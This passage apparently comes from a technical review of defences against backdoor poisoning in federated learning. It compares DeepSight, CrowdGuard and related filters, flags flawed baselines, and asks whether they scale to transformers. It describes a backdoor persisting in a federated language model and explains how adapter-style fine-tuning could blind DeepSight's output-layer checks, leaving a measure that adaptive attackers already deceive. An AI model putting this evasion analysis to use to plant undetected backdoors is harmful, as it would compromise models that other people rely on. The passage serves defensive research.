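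### How far to trust a competitor's baseline

Researchers who propose a new defence usually compare it with older ones, but they have much less reason to tune the older defences carefully than their own. The *CrowdGuard* test of *BaFFLe* on an immature model may be one example.

Mistakes in the code can have the same effect. Dao and colleagues found that the official code for the 3DFed attack calculated *DeepSight*'s cluster distances incorrectly. This seriously weakened its ability to detect poisoned models, so tests using that code would have underestimated it. They warn that their own benchmark may also contain errors, and that FLAME's clustering algorithm, which *DeepSight* also uses, is sensitive to settings such as the minimum cluster size. That setting could matter a great deal in a round of ten models with one attacker.

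More recent comparisons have the same limitation. *FedSurrogate* reports that it wrongly flags fewer than 10% of honest clients, while the closest older defence with similar protection flags 31% to 32%. It also criticises the client-side validation in *FLShield*, because an honest client with unusual data can look inconsistent with the others. This weakness is plausible, but the criticism comes from a paper that proposes a replacement, so it is not independent.

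The low TPR of *DeepSight* on CIFAR-10 is more convincing than most baseline results because it appears in the original paper, a competitor's paper and a benchmark. Bad tuning by one team cannot explain all three results. The high BA in *BackFed* is less certain because it comes from a single implementation that may lack the clipping step.

### Small networks and the gap at transformers

The two founding papers tested small models by current standards:

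| Paper | Data | Model |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSight | Reddit posts | Two recurrent (LSTM) layers with 200 neurons each |
| DeepSight | Network traffic | Two recurrent (GRU) layers with 128 neurons each |
| DeepSight | CIFAR-10 | A light version of ResNet-18 |
| DeepSight | MNIST | Two convolutional and two fully connected layers |
| CrowdGuard | CIFAR-10 | A light version of ResNet-18 |
| CrowdGuard | MNIST | A small convolutional network |

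*DeepSight* includes no tests on transformers, and *CrowdGuard* includes none on text. Most current language models are transformers, which process many words together rather than one at a time as recurrent networks do.

*BackFed* does include a transformer, ALBERT, a compact 12-layer language model. Dao and colleagues trained it to classify tweets as positive or negative, with 50 clients per round, and attacked it for 200 rounds. BA stayed above 95% during the attack and for 200 rounds afterwards. Accuracy on ordinary tweets fell by more than three percentage points at first, then gradually recovered. A recurrent network trained on Reddit posts was equally vulnerable. The paper reports no defence results for either language model, so it shows that a backdoor can persist in a federated transformer but not whether any of these filters would detect it.

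The existing results may not carry over to large pretrained language models. When many clients adapt such a model, they often train only a small set of added weights and leave the output layer unchanged. Honest and malicious clients would then both send an output layer identical to the global model's. *DeepSight*'s cosine distances, NEUPs and label counts all come from changes to that layer, so they could not be used to tell these clients apart. Only the DDifs would remain, and *DeepSight*'s adaptive attacker deceived that measure. The attacker who left the output layer alone failed in the original tests, but those tests used a small recurrent network, and a large pretrained model already has many more features that a backdoor could use.

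*CrowdGuard* does not depend on the output layer, and the added weights would be quick to send. But its clients would still have to run every submitted model on their own text and compare the activations at every layer, inside an enclave large enough to hold the full model. Its published experiments used small image networks, so they do not show whether its score would still separate poisoned models from benign ones across dozens of transformer layers.
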